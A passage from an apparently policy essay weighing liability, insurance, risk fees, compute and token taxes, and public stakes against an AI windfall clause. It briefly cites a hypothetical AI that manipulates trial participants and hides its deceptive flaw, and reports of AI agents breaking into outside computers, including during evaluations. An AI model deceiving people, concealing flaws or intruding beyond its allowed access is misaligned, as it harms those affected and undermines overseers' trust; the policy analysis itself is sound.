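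His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The firm responsible can afford to compensate them. But their case also reveals that the system deceives people, which nobody intended, and a more capable system with the same flaw might hide it until it could do far more damage.

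The size of the extra payment would depend on how many near misses occur for every catastrophe:

damages per near miss = harm from a catastrophe ÷ near misses per catastrophe

If a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm and there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, a firm should pay $100 billion per near miss, which a firm worth $1 trillion could do. If there are only ten near misses per catastrophe, the payment rises to $10 trillion, and the firm is judgement-proof again. Weil accepts that his proposal would do little to prevent catastrophes that come without warning.

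Nobody knows the real ratio of incidents to catastrophes, but a court hearing a case about one of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents would have to estimate it. The developer would owe a hundred times more under one of the two guesses above than under the other. Cristian Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to vary widely and to leave out much of what experts know, so a developer might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research.

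The proposal also faces legal obstacles. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's article on the proposal, explains that American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on harm that could have happened but did not. Legislators would probably have to change both rules. Trout adds that the payments might violate the constitutional right to due process.

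The proposal could also lead developers to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. A developer might train its system to avoid the small deceptions that lead to lawsuits while leaving the underlying flaw in place. Weil acknowledged this danger in the discussion of his summary. He would set the damages according to how closely the two kinds of harm are linked, so that a firm pays most when the same precautions would prevent both. The court would then also have to estimate how close that link is.

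### A price on risk before the work starts

*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) takes a more direct approach. The paper, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite for the idea of internalising external costs, is about dangerous experiments on viruses. In 2012, scientists made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help with vaccines and surveillance, while critics feared it could start a pandemic. The American government paused its funding of such work and commissioned a study, which estimated the risks of an accident in numbers but could describe the benefits only in words.

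Farquhar and colleagues propose adding the price of the risk to the cost of each project. The people who award grants would then judge its scientific merit against its full cost, as they already do with salaries and equipment. For example, suppose an experiment costs $1 million and has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that does $10 trillion of harm. The risk adds $10 million, so the funder would have to think the experiment worth $11 million. A laboratory that made the accident ten times less likely could offer the same experiment for $2 million. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

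A government body could estimate the price and collect the charge, or the law could make laboratories liable for accidents and require them to buy insurance, leaving insurers to set the price. Insurers lose money if they underestimate the risk, so they have a reason to estimate it accurately. Insurance needs a clear rule about who is liable, however. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England through badly maintained drains, but nobody could show that a particular party had been negligent. Farmers, consumers and the government bore the costs.

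A government charge doesn't depend on tracing the harm afterwards, so it could also cover misuse, such as a terrorist learning from a published experiment. But laboratories would have a reason to lobby for low estimates of the harm, and officials lose no money of their own when they get them wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues worry that laboratories will hide accidents if reporting them raises what they pay. They suggest barring insurers from raising premiums after a reported accident, or leaving recent accidents out of the government's estimate. This conflicts with Weil's approach, in which a near miss leads to a very large bill. Protecting firms that report near misses helps everyone learn from these incidents, but it reduces the firms' incentive to prevent them.

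Either version would charge for the risk before anyone ran the experiment, and charge less for a safer experiment. A windfall payment does neither, which supports Larks's objection to citing the paper in favor of the clause.

### Lessons from nuclear power

The United States has required nuclear plant operators to insure against a possible catastrophe since 1957, when Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act. The Act makes operators strictly liable for accidents and requires them to buy as much insurance as the market offers. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators share the extra cost through a pool. Farquhar and colleagues put this pool at more than $10 billion in 2017, or about $100 million for each of roughly 100 reactors.

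Liability stops at a cap, which makes the risk insurable but means that operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Weil thinks a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. Operators also don't have to set the pooled money aside in advance, so victims depend on the industry being able to pay after an accident that might damage all of it.

The government also used to charge operators a fee for covering losses beyond their private insurance. Trout explains that the fee was a fixed rate multiplied by the plant's maximum power, so an operator could lower it only by building a smaller plant. A windfall payment has a similar weakness because it depends on profit, so reducing the risk of harm doesn't in itself lower the payment.

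In other respects, nuclear insurance seems to have made plants safer. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) describes how a single pool of insurers covers the industry's liability to outsiders and sends specialist engineers to inspect plants. Plant operators also insure each other through a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), whose members must join a safety institute. When one operator ignored the institute's warnings, the institute raised them with the operator's board and the nuclear regulator, and two senior executives lost their jobs. Each operator has a reason to care how the others behave, because a serious accident anywhere would hurt them all.

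Trout proposes a similar system for AI catastrophes that insurers can still cover. Developers would be strictly liable up to a cap and would have to carry insurance. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mainly make them reduce their activity. Insurance could also correct for overconfidence. The firms that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay for the risk now, based on the insurer's estimate instead of their own.

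### How much risk can insurers carry?

Compulsory insurance would give the developer in the table a reason to take more care, because doing so lowers an accurate premium. If the insurance covered the full $200 billion, the premium would be $1 billion with the advanced programme and $200 million with the comprehensive one, so the firm would choose the comprehensive one.

But no insurer sells that much cover. Trout's later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), puts the limit for a single company at about $20 billion, even when it combines several policies. With that cover and $5 billion of its own at stake, the developer would choose the advanced programme, because the comprehensive one would cost it $50 million more overall. The comprehensive programme becomes the cheapest only when the total at stake exceeds $37.5 billion.

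For a firm worth $1 trillion, $20 billion of insurance adds just 2% to what it could pay. Trout agrees that insurance can't do much about the judgement-proof problem at the largest firms. He expects most of the benefit to come from insurers' inspections and safety research, and recommends a single specialised insurer or a mutual that covers a few major developers against catastrophes. (He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the article.)

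Experience with cyber insurance is less encouraging. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) found that insurers struggled to predict attacks or to work out which defences prevented them. Many relied on questionnaires and set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. Competition also discouraged thorough inspections, which might annoy customers. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

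Trout draws on nuclear insurance, while Schwarcz and Wolff draw on cyber insurance, which explains much of their disagreement. Nuclear insurers cover a small number of similar plants and don't have to compete for customers, whereas cyber insurers compete to cover thousands of varied businesses. There are few developers of the most advanced AI, as there are few nuclear operators, but AI changes far more quickly than reactors do. A single insurer could inspect these developers without fear of losing them to a competitor, but it might still not know which precautions work.

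Insurance also depends on liability. A comment published by the Institute for Law & AI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warned that insurance alone is unlikely to make AI companies bear their costs. If nobody can successfully sue a developer, its insurer has little to pay and little reason to demand better safety.

Many insurers have been moving away from covering AI. In 2025, Trout reported that brokers still expected existing policies to cover most of the small AI accidents seen so far. Those policies almost certainly excluded warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the economy was largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. Recamara (2026) reports in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* that since January 2026 insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general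 liability policies. Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 records of such exclusions were in force by August, and no product in the ordinary state-regulated market replaced the lost cover.

The exclusions have also spread to policies that cover professional mistakes (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*). The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Meanwhile, a few specialist insurers and start-ups, including Armilla AI and Testudo, have begun to offer cover designed for AI, according to a post from the Institute for Law & AI.

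Most of this news concerns businesses that use AI, not the developers that build it. A business that loses insurance cover because of an exclusion has more of its own money at stake, so it may choose AI tools more carefully. But if it is too small to pay for the harm it causes, its victims may receive nothing.

### Charging for catastrophes that nobody can insure

Trout proposes that the government charge developers for risks too large for any insurer to cover. A developer would pay a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the danger. The money could fund safety research. Unlike liability, the fee would work even for human extinction, because the developer pays before it trains the system.

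The accuracy of the fee depends on the estimates behind it. Trout suggests asking many experts and paying them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted, and in theory experts earn the most by answering honestly if nearly everyone else does too. Developers would take part because they know the most about their systems, but they would also want a low fee, so the government could ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee.

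A small disagreement among experts about the risk of catastrophe would greatly change the fee. If a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm, the fee would be $100 billion at a 0.1% risk and $1 trillion at a 1% risk. Honest experts could easily disagree by that much, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk.

### Taxes on computing and use

A government could tax something that is easier to measure than each system's danger. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Developers already charge many customers by the token. With a 10% tax, a developer would pay the government 10 cents for every dollar it bills. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would also receive money.

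Data centre operators would check the developer's count. If they couldn't verify it from outside, the government could charge a standard amount based on the average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors could examine how the model produced its text. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that reliable outside checks don't exist yet, and that businesses could avoid the tax by running free models on their own computers.

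The tax is meant to replace lost tax revenue from workers' wages and to soften AI's economic effects, not to prevent catastrophes. But it would do little to discourage firms from replacing workers, because it applies only to final consumers, a limit meant to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaces a clerk with AI is buying the AI as a business input, so it would pay no tax. The automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas studied would apply to that replacement.

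If the government removed the exemption, the tax would still follow the developer's revenue, because it is a percentage of the price. In the earlier example of a price war, cheaper AI leads firms to replace more workers but cuts their spending on AI by more than half. A 10% tax would then raise $86.50 for every 100 original jobs, down from $199.50. A fixed charge per task would instead raise more as firms replaced more workers.

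Some governments might prefer to tax computing operations directly. Irwin and colleagues object that if a developer finds a way to produce the same text with half the computing, this tax falls by half, although the text replaces just as much human work. The objection is good if the aim is to tax lost jobs. For catastrophic risk, a computing tax has the advantage of also covering training and internal use, when a developer may have nothing to sell. OpenAI would have paid something under a computing tax for the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, but nothing under a token tax on sales.

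Use and computing are therefore better indicators than profit of when harm may begin, and a developer can owe a tax on either while it is losing money. But they are still poor indicators of how careful a developer is. A developer would owe the same computing tax for a careless training run as for a careful one of the same size, and would owe more if it used extra computing for safety tests.

Irwin and colleagues also suggest delaying the token tax until AI profits or economic growth pass a high threshold, to protect innovation. The delay would give up much of the tax's advantage in timing. Companies might also move to countries with lower taxes, and the United States might retaliate against a foreign tax that falls mainly on American companies, as it threatened to do over digital services taxes.

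### When taxes and liability are not enough

Two economic models explain why a government might need to control what developers do as well as charge them for the harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, studies AI whose effects on outsiders are highly uncertain. It finds that neither requiring a regulator's approval nor requiring tests is enough by itself to reach the best result. When testing is cheap, requiring tests and making developers liable comes close, even if the developers can't pay for all the harm.

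An example shows why combining liability with required testing works. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion has built a system with a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause $100 trillion of harm. A $20 billion test would find the flaw. With liability alone, the firm would skip the test, because it can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, which makes its expected loss only $10 billion. If the law requires the test and it reveals the flaw, releasing the system would certainly cost the firm its whole value. The firm will therefore hold the system back unless it expects to earn more than $1 trillion before the harm occurs.

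This depends on how good the test is. If it detected only half of such flaws, the firm would still release a system with an expected harm of about $500 billion. AI tests can also be dangerous, as when Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers during evaluations.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find that when society is still learning about a powerful technology's risks, adoption should start slowly and usually speed up later. If the possible damage is large and increases with the technology's power, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly at first. Firms that don't pay for all the damage adopt such technologies too quickly.

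Acemoglu and Lensman also find that applying the same rules to every industry helps but generally isn't enough. For example, suppose AI would earn $10 billion in advertising and do $1 billion of expected harm there, while in power grids it would earn $40 billion and do $60 billion of expected harm. A uniform tax large enough to keep AI out of power grids would have to exceed $40 billion, so it would also keep AI out of advertising. It would be better to allow AI in advertising and forbid it in power grids until people know more about the danger.

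Rules like these require regulators to know which uses and systems are dangerous. Weil doubts that they do, and would leave that judgment to developers, who know their systems best and would have to pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that developers also have reasons to avoid discovering or revealing the danger. He would require them to investigate their systems' risks and have independent experts or officials check the work. The two positions overlap, because a court or an insurer would need much of the same information to charge developers correctly.

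### The law in the United States and the European Union

Neither the United States nor the European Union makes AI developers pay in advance for the risk they create. Ramakrishnan describes American regulation of AI development in 2026 as weak, which leaves ordinary lawsuits as the main way to make developers there pay for harm.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large AI companies to report the risks of their systems and the safeguards they use. A year earlier, the governor had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which put more weight on liability. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The limit doesn't prevent victims from suing, but the penalty would hardly matter to a company worth hundreds of billions. Schwarcz and Wolff still welcome the law because the reports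 could give insurers and governments data they lack. New York has also passed a law that requires safety measures against catastrophic harm.

The European Union relies more on rules that apply before harm happens. Its AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, an approach that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) calls preventive. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, which would be $2.4 billion on revenue of $80 billion. But the fine is for breaking the rules, so a company that follows them owes nothing for the risk that remains.

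The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI win compensation, but later withdrew it. The European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. A separate directive on defective products is due to extend strict liability to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. That directive will help people injured by faulty AI products, but they will still have to show that the product was defective, and the directive does nothing about harm too large for the developer to pay for.

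### The tools compared with the windfall clause

The table compares how well each policy could make a developer take account of three kinds of harm.

| Policy | Catastrophe | Accidents | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence law | Weak, because the firm can't pay for most of the harm | Useful where victims can prove carelessness | None |
| Strict liability | Weak, for the same reason | Stronger, because victims need not prove carelessness | None |
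| Damages for near misses | Strong only if near misses are common and courts can judge the larger risk | Adds to ordinary damages | None |
| Compulsory insurance | Limited to about $20 billion per firm | Useful if insurers can measure care | None |
| Government fee for risk | Strong if the estimates are good | Useful for large accidents, too costly for small ones | None |
| Computing tax | Rough, because careful and careless firms pay the same | Rough, for the same reason | Rough, because computing is a poor measure of work replaced |
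| Token tax | None before the developer sells the system | Weak | Weak as proposed, because business use is exempt |
| Required tests and limits on use | Strong if regulators can find the danger safely | Useful | Can slow job losses but doesn't charge for them |
| Windfall clause | No charge for risk, though a large pledge might slow a race | No charge for harm | Can compensate workers later but doesn't reduce job losses |

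## Can a windfall clause be redesigned or combined with other policies to correct more?

Economists have a rule of thumb, usually credited to Jan Tinbergen, that a government with two separate aims needs at least two policies. In the robot factory example, a tax of $80 per robot reduces the noise to the efficient level but gives the nurses nothing. A city that also wants to compensate the nurses can pay them from the tax revenue. If it set a higher tax to raise more money for them, the factory would stop making some robots that are worth more than the harm they do.

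By this rule, liability, insurance and fees on risk should deter harm, and the windfall clause should share the gains. But the first three leave a lot of harm undeterred, especially when a developer could never pay for the damage. Changing the clause might help deter some of that harm.

### Charging careless developers more

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest six ways to vary the windfall function, such as moving the brackets or capping profits, but none ties a firm's payment to how safely it behaves. A clause could do this by raising a signatory's rate after a serious incident or a failed outside audit.

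Under a flat 50% clause, the developer that expects to earn $100 billion from a fast plan or $80 billion from a careful one still profits more from the fast plan, keeping $50 billion rather than $40 billion. If it instead owed 20% after passing an audit and 50% after failing, it would keep $64 billion from the careful plan but only $50 billion from the fast one, so it would choose the careful plan.

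If careful developers always pass the audit, these rates work as long as auditors catch the fast plan more than 53% of the time. But the rates have to be further apart when the fast plan earns more relative to the careful one. If the careful plan earned only $40 billion, the rate for failing would have to exceed 68%, even with perfect audits.

A conduct-linked rate could also influence a developer that has no profits yet. Suppose each serious incident adds five percentage points to a signatory's rate on profit above 1% of GWP. For a firm with a 20% chance of a $5 trillion profit in a given year, one incident raises the expected payment for that year by about $38 billion. A young firm might be unable to pay a fine that large, but it can give up part of a future windfall. For a firm with a 1% chance of the same profit, the increase is less than $2 billion. Like Weil's damages for near misses,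 the surcharge could do little about a catastrophe that comes without warning.

Someone would have to judge the firms' conduct. The distributor would receive more money whenever a firm failed, so it couldn't be neutral, and an auditor whom the developer chose and paid would have the opposite bias. Insurers may be better judges because their own money is at stake. Trout describes a study of American nuclear insurers, whose premiums implied that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. A report for the government had estimated once in 20,000 years. The accident record later showed that the insurers were closer. A clause could therefore raise a developer's rate whenever its insurer raised the premium for safety reasons.

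The harder problem is that firms would have a reason to hide incidents. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn that companies suppress the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. They cite evidence of this from cyber insurance and expect the same with AI. Hiding an incident can be easy when the victims don't notice it, and the victims of two of the break-ins by Anthropic's models didn't notice them.

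The clause could charge more for hidden incidents that are later discovered than for reported ones. If a reported incident adds five points to the rate and outsiders discover 30% of hidden ones, each discovered incident has to add at least 17 points to remove the financial incentive to hide it. If outsiders discover only 10%, it has to add at least 50.

Trout and colleagues want governments to require companies to disclose severe incidents. They also want a database for voluntary, anonymous reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation. An anonymous report can't be used to raise a particular company's rate, so if those reports stayed anonymous, a windfall clause could charge only for the severe incidents. Firms would then argue about which incidents were severe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts similar disputes in insurance over what counts as an "AI incident".

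### Sharing the bill for an accident

A clause could also require signatories to pay after harm occurs, whether or not anyone had earned a windfall. The developer that caused an accident would pay as much as it could, and the other signatories would cover the rest, much as American nuclear operators share the cost of a large accident under the Price–Anderson Act.

Suppose five signatories are worth $1 trillion each, and one of them has a 1% chance of causing $3 trillion of harm. Its own expected loss is $10 billion. The other four would owe $500 billion each after the accident, so their expected losses are $5 billion each, or $20 billion together. The five firms' expected losses add up to $30 billion, which is the whole expected harm.

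The other four now have a reason to care how the fifth behaves. If $12 billion of extra testing would remove the danger, the fifth firm would not pay for it alone, because it has only $10 billion at stake. But all five would gain if they split the cost.

They might still fail to agree, since each would prefer the others to pay. Trout and colleagues suggest that a mutual, like the one nuclear operators own, could set common standards, fund safety research and put pressure on careless members. They think traditional insurers should contribute expertise but can't supply most of the money. The mutual could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a disaster happens. But these bonds are expensive and cover only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.

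The order of payment affects each firm's incentives. If all five signatories split the $3 trillion equally, the firm at fault would pay $600 billion instead of everything it had. Its expected loss would fall from $10 billion to $6 billion, giving it less reason to be careful.

Any such fund is weak because an AI disaster could impoverish all its members at once. Trout and colleagues expect a serious accident at one leading AI company to damage the reputation of them all. If it halved the other four firms' value, $500 billion would be all each had left. Careful firms might also refuse to join a fund that made them pay for a reckless rival, unless riskier members paid more.

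Nuclear power also provides a precedent for spreading the cost across borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes the Paris Convention, under which private insurance covers at least €700 million of an accident's cost, national funds at least €500 million and the member states jointly at least €300 million. Developers in different countries could make a similar arrangement by contract, without waiting for a treaty. But these minimums total €1.5 billion, which is about 0.05% of the harm in the example if a euro is worth roughly a dollar.

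### Compensating people who lose their work

A payment can compensate displaced workers even if it deters nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the clause as a possible "unemployability insurance" for people who lose their jobs to automation.

However, the money may come too late. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) studies an economy in which AI replaces some workers, such as routine coders, while others are needed to build it. The replaced workers find other jobs but earn less, and the builders' wages rise faster than the economy grows. If one company controls AI, its profit at first grows more slowly than the replaced workers' losses. Even a tax that took all of it could not make up for those losses, so the government would also have to tax the builders' wages. Later the profit overtakes the losses, and a tax on profit is enough.

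Suppose displaced workers lose $200 billion a year early on, while the only AI company earns $50 billion. The company would owe nothing under the illustrative windfall function, although its entire profit would cover a quarter of the losses. If the losses later reached $500 billion and the profit $2 trillion, the company would owe $174 billion, about a third of the losses. If two companies earned $1 trillion each instead, neither would reach the 20% bracket, and together they would owe less than $18 billion.

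Competition could displace more workers while leaving less money to compensate them. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist charges more for AI than competing firms would, so businesses use less of it and replace fewer workers. With full competition, businesses replace more workers and there is no monopoly profit to share.

A clause meant for compensation would need to start paying earlier. It could have lower thresholds, apply to the combined profits of all signatories, or give the distributor shares that it could sell before any windfall. Each change would make signing more expensive. A government could also use general taxes to support workers first and recover the cost from the windfall later, but it would bear the loss if no windfall came.

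The distributor would also have to reserve the money for the people who lost out. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a government generally has to earmark revenue from AI taxes if it wants the money to reach particular groups, such as authors whose books trained the models or communities with higher electricity bills. It cites California, which raised its tobacco tax after a 2016 ballot measure and directed part of the revenue to programmes such as tobacco education in schools. Displaced workers are harder to identify. Requiring proof that someone had lost a job to AI would exclude young people who were never hired.

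Some people who lose out will be far from any AI company. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automation may weaken poorer countries' main advantage in trade, which is cheap labour. If people in rich countries lose their jobs first, they may also buy fewer goods from poor countries. A garment worker could then lose her job even if her factory never used AI. A windfall clause could pay her because the body distributing its money can spend it anywhere, whereas a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it.

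Countries that don't host a leading developer might also bargain for a share. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a stake when public money, infrastructure or data helps an AI business. He notes that some firms in Britain have had to accept grid connection dates as late as 2033. A company might give up part of a data centre's profits to be connected sooner. But bargaining only helps countries that have something developers want.

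### Making the contribution compulsory

A government could stop waiting for volunteers. On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax of 50% on the largest American AI companies, which they would pay in shares. The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* sets out the main terms:

- The tax applies to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. It falls due 90 days after the bill becomes law, or within 90 days of a company's reaching the threshold.
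- Companies with other lines of business must separate them from AI, so that the public owns a share of the AI business alone.
- A commission of seven members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, manages the shares. At most four may belong to one party.
- The fund pays out 5% of its value each year, partly in cash to the public.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that his proposed fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Sanders argues that the public should share the wealth AI creates because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

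The bill avoids two of the clause's main problems, because a front-runner can't refuse to take part and the public gets its shares before any windfall. But owning half of a company doesn't in itself make the company careful. The other owners would still earn more from the fast plan, because the fund would take half of the gain from either plan.

The bill relies on shareholder votes to change what companies do. Sanders wants the commission to block decisions that hurt the public, and with half of the votes it could stop anything that needs a majority. But in most companies, shareholders elect directors and approve mergers. They don't decide how much testing to do before a training run, so the commission would have to influence those choices through the directors it helped to elect.

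It would also have many aims, including worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the fund's solvency. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) argues that the government can't keep using its shares both to regulate companies and to raise money, because it would have to sell them to collect most of their value. The bill doesn't let the fund sell its shares, according to Roll Call, so its payments would have to come from dividends. Cameron points out that technology companies typically pay about a tenth of the 5% that Sanders promises. At that rate, the $1,000 would be about $100.

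The effect on investment depends on when a company becomes subject to the tax. If an established developer hands over half its shares and then sells new ones at a fair price, the new investors get full value for their money. O'Keefe and colleagues see the same advantage in an earlier proposal for a public fund that would acquire AI shares at the start. But investors would have to believe that the government would never repeat a one-time tax.

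A start-up's investors, by contrast, would know the tax was coming. Suppose they put in $100 million for a one-in-five chance of shares worth $600 million. On average they get back $120 million, but if the tax takes half the shares after a success, that average falls to $60 million and they won't invest. The threshold also creates a sudden drop in the owners' wealth. If a company worth $4 billion with sales of $199 million sold another $1 million of AI services, its owners would lose $2 billion in shares. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the brackets of their windfall function to prevent such jumps.

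The tax might also face a court challenge. O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that American companies could demand compensation if the government took their shares. Taking the shares would have little point if the government had to pay $7 trillion for them.

Other proposals would take less. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that Sam Altman had suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to an American fund. Cameron cites a later report that Altman had privately rejected such a plan. President Trump has also talked about giving the public a stake, and said in an October interview that he "might" do it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that taxes on AI companies or higher taxes on capital gains could finance a basic income. Neither tax would require the government to own shares.

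### When a government profits from the companies it regulates

All public stakes create a conflict of interest. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst whom Leddy quotes in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, says the government can't stay neutral towards AI companies it partly owns, because it also buys from, taxes and investigates them. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that a fund may protect the companies from regulation and competition. But Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits.

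Voters would have the same conflict. If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by a tenth, a $1,000 dividend would fall by $100. Suppose the rule also lowered each person's yearly risk of death by 0.01 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that would be worth $1,000 to each person, ten times the lost dividend. But people would notice the smaller cheque and could not identify whose lives the rule had saved.

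American states have already experienced a conflict like this with tobacco. In 1998, the four largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states, partly to cover the cost of treating sick smokers. Five years later, an Illinois judge ordered one of the companies, Philip Morris, to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and required a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. The company said that posting the bond might make it miss a $2.5 billion payment to the states. The chief legal officers of 37 states asked the judge to reduce the bond, the Los Angeles Times reported in *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*.

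The states had sued the tobacco industry over the harm it did, but now they were helping Philip Morris, one of its largest companies, in a case that smokers had won. The states argued in a brief that the company's appeal bond threatened their "vital interests", according to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris' Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*. The judge lowered the bond to $6.8 billion, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Judge Slashes Philip Morris' Appeal Bond*.

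Some states had another reason to worry, because they planned to borrow against future tobacco payments. Governing reports that Virginia cancelled a $767 million bond sale that April, as investors doubted that the payments would continue. The brief also cited the need to fund tobacco prevention. *Real Issue in Illinois Case is…*, by the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, objected that states were spending far less on prevention than health officials recommended.

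In their request, which the Washington State Attorney General published, the attorneys general also asked for a bond large enough to protect Illinois consumers. They threatened to sue Philip Morris if it missed the payment. California stood to lose more than any other state, about $331 million, but did not sign. A government's dependence on a company's money doesn't always determine what it does, but in this case it led most of the states to ask the court for a smaller bond.

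*The influence of political bias in state pension funds* (Bradley, Pantzalis and Yuan, 2015) found that these funds favour local companies and politically connected ones, hold on to well-connected local companies for longer, and earn lower returns because of the political bias. Sanders's fund couldn't choose its companies in this way, but politics could still affect how it voted its shares.

Norway limits the conflict by investing its oil money in thousands of companies around the world, so no single industry determines how much the fund earns. An AI fund could do the same if it were allowed to gradually sell its shares and buy others. It would then lose its shareholder votes, but a separate regulator could set safety rules without worrying about the dividend.

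Sanders's bill forbids the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money. Donald Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that public ownership would give the government a reason to make sure these companies never fail. Trout and colleagues argue that no government can credibly promise to refuse help in a disaster, whether or not it owns shares.

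### Fitting the clause around taxes and lawsuits

If a government taxes a windfall that a signatory has already promised to give away, either the tax or the promised payment may have to be reduced. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively recommend that an appropriate tax take precedence over the clause. They think a fair global tax should replace the clause, but a badly designed national tax should not replace a working global clause. A firm could ask an independent international body to decide whether a particular tax should take precedence.

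Suppose a signatory owes the distributor $174 billion, and its home government introduces a windfall tax of $100 billion. If the clause credits the tax in full, the firm pays $100 billion to the government and $74 billion to the distributor. The firm's total bill doesn't change, so it has no reason to resist the tax. The government can therefore take money from people abroad at no cost to its own company. If the clause instead credits only the tax revenue that the government spends abroad, say $10 billion, the distributor receives $164 billion. The firm would then pay $264 billion in total, and might refuse to sign such a clause.

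The clause should never let a developer subtract a tax that charges for harm from its windfall payment. If a careless developer owed an extra $10 billion in risk fees and could subtract them, its carelessness would cost it nothing. The contract should also calculate profit before deducting court damages, so that the distributor doesn't bear part of them.

After a large accident, a firm may be unable to pay both its victims and the distributor. Suppose it has $300 billion left but owes $400 billion in damages and $174 billion under the clause. If the two claims rank equally, the victims receive $209 billion and the distributor $91 billion. If the victims rank first, they receive the whole $300 billion. The firm loses everything in both cases, so the ranking affects compensation but not deterrence.

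The distributor could also keep some of the money in reserve for victims of an accident, since a firm's earlier payments would reduce what it could later pay them. This would fit well with Trout's plan for capped liability, under which victims could sue only the developer. If the cap were $200 billion and the harm $500 billion, the reserve could help cover the remaining $300 billion. But the distributor shouldn't require victims to give up their lawsuits in return, since the developer would then escape part of the cost.

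A distributor that ranked behind the victims would have a strong financial reason to hope they lost in court. It might ask a judge to be lenient with the firm, as the 37 attorneys general did for Philip Morris. The contract should therefore forbid the distributor from taking the firm's side in such cases.
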